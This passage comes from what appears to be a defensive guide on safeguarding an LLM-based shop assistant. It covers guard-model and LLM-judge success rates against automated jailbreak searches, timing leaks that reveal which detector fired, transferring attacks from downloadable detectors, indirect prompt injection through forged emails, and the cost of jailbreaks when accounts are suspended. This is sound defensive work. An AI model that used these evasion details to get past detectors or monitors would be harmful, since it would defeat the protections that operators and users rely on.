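The most effective layer can also depend on the type of attacker. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment on Vicuna, an older open model, an automated search succeeded on 74% of goals with no defence. The experiment tested seven safeguards separately. A guard model cut the success rate to 3%, another safeguard cut it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. A different search, with a thirtieth of the budget, succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time. A company that chose its layers based only on the first search would have overestimated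 the guard model.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also predicted the whole stack's performance from each safeguard's separate results, then measured the assembled stack. The predictions underestimated the attack success rate wherever the data allowed a clear comparison. They also put the refusal rate for harmless test prompts at 60%, but the measured rate was 83%. One possible reason is that the safeguards run in sequence, and some change the text that the next one receives. These errors are another reason to test the complete application.

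McKenzie and colleagues advise operators to make all refusals alike in wording and response time, so that attackers can't tell which layer blocked a request. The shop could use one refusal message for every cause and keep the details in its own log. Differences in response time are harder to hide if the shop saves money by sending only suspicious text to a slow LLM judge. An attacker might notice the extra second and learn that the first detector had flagged the text.

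### Suspending accounts after repeated flags

The contest let participants fail as often as they liked, but a live service doesn't have to. Each message that a text detector blocks is also evidence about the account that sent it. If the shop counts the blocked messages from each account and uses the totals in its account monitoring, a detector that misses some attacks can still expose an attacker who makes many attempts.

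Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that an automated search got past the classifiers protecting Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The search needed hundreds of thousands of queries, which cost a few hundred dollars, and it ran on accounts exempt from bans.

The effect of suspensions on such an attack is easy to estimate:

accounts needed ≈ attempts × share flagged ÷ flags allowed per account

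Suppose the shop suspends a support-chat account after ten flags and its detectors flag half of an attacker's messages, about the same share as in the contest. An account then lasts about 20 attempts. The table assumes a new account costs the attacker $20 and takes 15 minutes to set up. Two rows use the contest's mean numbers of attempts, although the contest's attacks arrived by email.

| Attempts needed | Flags | Accounts used | Cost of accounts | Time to set them up |
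|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 2 | $40 | 30 minutes |
| 89 (text classifier) | 45 | 5 | $100 | 1.25 hours |
| 506 (LLM judge) | 253 | 26 | $520 | 6.5 hours |
| 600,000 (automated search) | 300,000 | 30,000 | $600,000 | 7,500 hours |

Suspensions barely affect an attack that needs 40 attempts, but they raise the cost of the automated search from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. They also noticeably slow a moderately difficult attack. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although the institute's testers had eventually broken every system. Spending another 6.5 hours opening accounts would nearly double the length of a seven-hour attack.

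#### When suspension doesn't help

If new accounts are free and a program can open them, the values in the last two columns of the table fall almost to zero. The provider or the shop then needs something that links the accounts, such as a payment card. The earlier experiment on unlinkable identities showed that even an ideal monitor has little information to use without such a link.

An attacker can also practise on detectors that anyone can download or query. In a second version of their experiment, McKenzie and colleagues developed the attack on their own stack and then used it on a different one. It succeeded on 33% of the questions, with at most 40 attempts at each. Someone who wanted the answer to a single question might need only one or two accounts.

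Suspension is the wrong response to an indirect prompt injection, because the account that triggers the flag belongs to the victim. If the shop suspended employees whose inboxes contained ten forged emails, an outsider could lock out the whole support team. The shop should instead count flags against the sender's address or domain, although this only slows attackers down because they can easily get new addresses. A stolen key creates a similar problem, since the flagged account belongs to the company it was stolen from.

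Attacks that no detector flags don't count towards a suspension. If the detectors flagged 5% of an attacker's messages instead of half, each account would last about 200 attempts, and the attack that needs 506 attempts would take three accounts instead of 26. Account monitoring therefore can't make up for a text detector that misses almost everything.

#### Avoiding wrongful suspensions

A fixed limit of ten flags suits a person typing into a support chat. If false positives occur at random at a rate of 0.05%, an ordinary customer who sends 100 messages has almost no chance of reaching the limit. But false positives may cluster on certain topics. Some detectors flag about a third of harmless questions about security, so a customer who kept asking about a hacked account could reach ten flags after about 30 messages. The shop should start with a temporary suspension and have someone read the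 flagged messages before making it permanent.

The same limit would be far too low if the cloud provider applied it to the shop's account. With 100,000 requests a day and a false positive rate of 0.05%, the shop's assistant would trigger ten false flags in about five hours. A provider therefore has to consider the share of requests that are flagged as well as their number. Alternatively, it can count flags separately for each end user if the shop sends customer numbers with its requests.

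Some account monitors count similar queries instead of flagged ones, because a run of similar queries can mean that someone is gradually revising an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which concerns attacks on classifiers, warns that this method can wrongly flag a series of harmless queries, such as stills from a security camera. A shop that sends the model hundreds of nearly identical parcel photographs could also be wrongly flagged.

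#### Measuring the effect of suspensions

Account suspensions are hard to include in an adaptive test because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the time spent finding weaknesses separately from the time spent replacing banned accounts. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and each of these simulated bans adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer uses that time as the penalty.

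Suppose a tester needs 30 hours to reach a goal and would have lost 12 accounts along the way. If the second team needs 15 minutes to open each new account, suspensions add 3 hours, and the shop may decide that they are hardly worth the risk to honest customers. If an identity check raises the time per account to 5 hours, suspensions add 60 hours, for a total of 90.
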